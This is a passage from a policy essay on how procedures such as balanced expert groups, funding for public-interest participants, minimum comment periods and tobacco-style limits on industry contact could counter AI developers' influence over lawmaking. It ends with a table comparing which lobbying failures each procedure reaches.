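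This distinction weakens the Commission's argument that such rules would shut AI developers out of the standards committee. Companies already sit on expert groups as companies, so the Commission could apply that part of the rules to the committee without asking a Microsoft engineer to be neutral.

The United States has had a comparable law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, since 1972. It requires official advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and normally to meet in public.

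The evidence on balanced membership is mixed. In 2011 and again in 2014, the European Parliament froze part of the budget for expert groups because it thought companies dominated too many of them. This pressure helped bring about the 2016 rules. Two years later, Access Now still complained of industry dominance in the expert group on AI. "As far as possible" is a weak standard, and officials can meet it by counting a professor as an academic even if a technology company funds the professor's laboratory.

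Officials can also choose a format that the rules don't cover, such as the reality checks for the EU's digital omnibus packages, where most of the participants were companies. A rule requiring balanced participation would be harder to evade if it applied to any organised meeting about a planned law, whatever officials call it.

Declaring an interest can also backfire, as the experiment with the jar of coins showed. Declarations therefore work best where officials can act on them. For example, a chair who knows that an expert's employer sells the product under discussion could ask someone else to draft the relevant clause.

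### Paying for participation

Inviting a balanced range of groups doesn't help those that can't afford to attend. In standard-setting, the EU pays some of what it costs consumer groups and trade unions to participate.

In proceedings before California's utilities regulator, a consumer group can recover its costs from the utility if taking part would otherwise cause it significant financial hardship and if it made a substantial contribution to the decision. The utility's customers ultimately bear the cost. Canada's telecoms regulator can also order companies to pay the costs of public interest groups.

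Paying groups only if they make a substantial contribution discourages them from taking part just for the money. But they have to cover their own costs first, and California's state auditor found in 2013 that the state's utilities regulator was slow to reimburse them. A small illustrators' union, for example, could not wait a year to recover its expert's fee. A regulator could solve this by paying part of the cost in advance.

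A government could finance such a fund for AI with a fee on the largest developers. The EU already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The amounts would be small by industry standards. The EU's yearly grant to the consumer group ANEC, for all its work on standards, is close to what Google spends on lobbying in Germany.

Public funding can create a different dependence, since a group may hesitate to criticize the ministry that funds it. An independent body should therefore choose the recipients. Funding also doesn't give groups access to closed meetings, so a larger budget would not have got rights groups into the developers' workshops on the code.

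### Time to comment

Minimum consultation periods help people who don't follow a subject for a living. A trade association that has talked to officials for months can respond to a draft in days, but a writers' union has to find out about it, read it and consult its members. The EU's usual 12 weeks for a questionnaire and India's 30 days for a draft law are meant to give such groups time to respond.

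Governments can evade a minimum consultation period by declaring urgency, as the Commission did for the three laws that the Ombudsman criticised, or by consulting on a vague idea and then writing a detailed text without consulting on it. A second round on the actual draft would solve the second problem, but it would add weeks. The delay matters in AI, where a rule can be out of date soon after it takes effect.

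Courts in some countries can enforce adequate time for consultation and make a government repeat a flawed one, but they can't dictate its decision. British judges require a public body to consult while its proposals are still open to change, give enough information and time for an intelligent response, and take the responses conscientiously into account. In 2007, after a challenge by Greenpeace, the High Court ruled that the government's consultation on nuclear power had been seriously flawed. The government consulted again and, in January 2008, decided in favour of new nuclear power stations.

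### Limiting contact with an industry

The World Health Organization's tobacco control convention goes furthest in separating officials from an industry. Article 5.3 requires the convention's 183 parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom and India, to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. They recommend that officials meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and do so in the open. They also recommend that governments refuse the industry's help in drafting policy and reject partnerships and voluntary codes that it offers in place of binding rules.

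A similar rule for AI would have prohibited much of what the EU did. The developers' closed workshops, the voluntary code and the appointment of the Siemens chairman as envoy would have been hard to defend.

The case for treating AI developers this way rests partly on the claim that they use similar tactics. Tran and colleagues cite research that compares the AI industry with tobacco and fossil fuels, pointing to its funding of academic work and its control over the data and computing power that researchers need. The companies also have enormous sums at stake, and some of their leaders warn that the technology could be catastrophic. Limiting contact is one of the few measures that directly address cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's beliefs.

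But the tobacco rule depends on facts that don't hold for AI. Cigarettes kill up to half of the long-term users who don't quit, and governments want people to stop buying them. Most governments want people to use AI, and many buy it themselves. Health officials can learn what they need about smoking from doctors, but AI regulators need information about unpublished models that often only the developers have. Excluding developers could lead officials to write rules that nobody can apply, such as a duty to obey opt-out signals that web crawlers can't read.

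AI companies also disagree with each other more than cigarette makers do. Developers of large models, companies that build on them and companies that sell filtered training data often want different rules. If officials listened only to critics of the industry, they would hear less of this disagreement. It is also unclear who would count as part of the AI industry once banks, hospitals and car makers use the technology.

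The evidence from public comments doesn't fully support the comparison with tobacco either. A study that Tran and colleagues cite found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest or without peer review. Tran and colleagues studied comments on AI and found that businesses were not significantly more likely than others to cite their own organisation's work. Self-citation is only one kind of influence, but it is the kind where one might have expected businesses to use the tobacco industry's tactics.

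Article 5.3 has not solved the problem for tobacco either. In 2016 and again in 2023, the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission because departments outside the health field were not open enough about their contacts with the industry. Companies have more reason to approach the trade or finance department if the health department won't see them. The same would probably happen with AI, since almost every ministry has an interest in it.

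The tobacco rule's burden of proof is worth copying. Officials would have to record why they needed to meet a developer without others present, what they asked and what they learned, and publish the record within days, leaving out only real secrets. Developers could still explain how their models work, but they would lose the private follow-up meeting about the law's wording. A full tobacco-style exclusion of developers might make sense for a narrow class of products that a government has decided to eliminate, such as tools made to produce sexual images of children, because there is nothing left to negotiate.

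### Which failures each procedure reaches

In the table, "partly" covers procedures that reveal a failure without correcting it, as well as those that correct only some cases.

| Procedure | Hidden content | Hidden author | Unequal access | Unexplained change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US public docket | Yes, for written comments | Partly; agencies don't verify names | No | Partly; agencies must answer significant comments |
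| FCC-style memos on meetings | Yes, if lobbyists file honestly | Partly; they name who attended | Partly; they make it visible | No |
| Filing in two versions | Yes, except for the secrets | No | No | No |
| German upload duty | Yes, up to three months late | Yes, for clients and large funders | No | No |
| Counter-comments | No, but they test what is public | No | Partly | No |
| Legislative footprint | No | Partly; it names the contributor | No | Yes, if officials are candid |
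| Expert group rules | Partly, through minutes | Yes, for members | Partly | No |
| Funding for participants | No | No | Partly | No |
| Minimum comment periods | No | No | Partly | No |
| Limits on industry contact | Partly, through records | No | Yes | No |

None of these procedures reveals what a company left out. Quillmere could file two honest versions of its letter, upload both, answer every counter-comment and still not mention the tests that went well. Only a power to demand the full set of results would expose the omission, and regulators more often have that power once a law exists than while it is being written.

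Disclosure rules also miss beliefs that officials already share with companies. An official who thought outside tests were pointless before she met anyone from Quillmere has no interest to declare and no submission to name as the source of her view. Limits on contact may stop officials from forming such beliefs on the job, but they don't affect beliefs officials held before they were hired.

The procedures also work poorly when the important decision comes before the consultation, or when the government decides to do nothing. Both happened in British copyright policy, on the opt-out and on disclosure of training data. A footprint attached to a bill can't show why a duty was never put in one. Parliament partly filled this gap by ordering ministers to report on disclosure. They had to give reasons for not acting, but didn't have to show whose arguments they had accepted.
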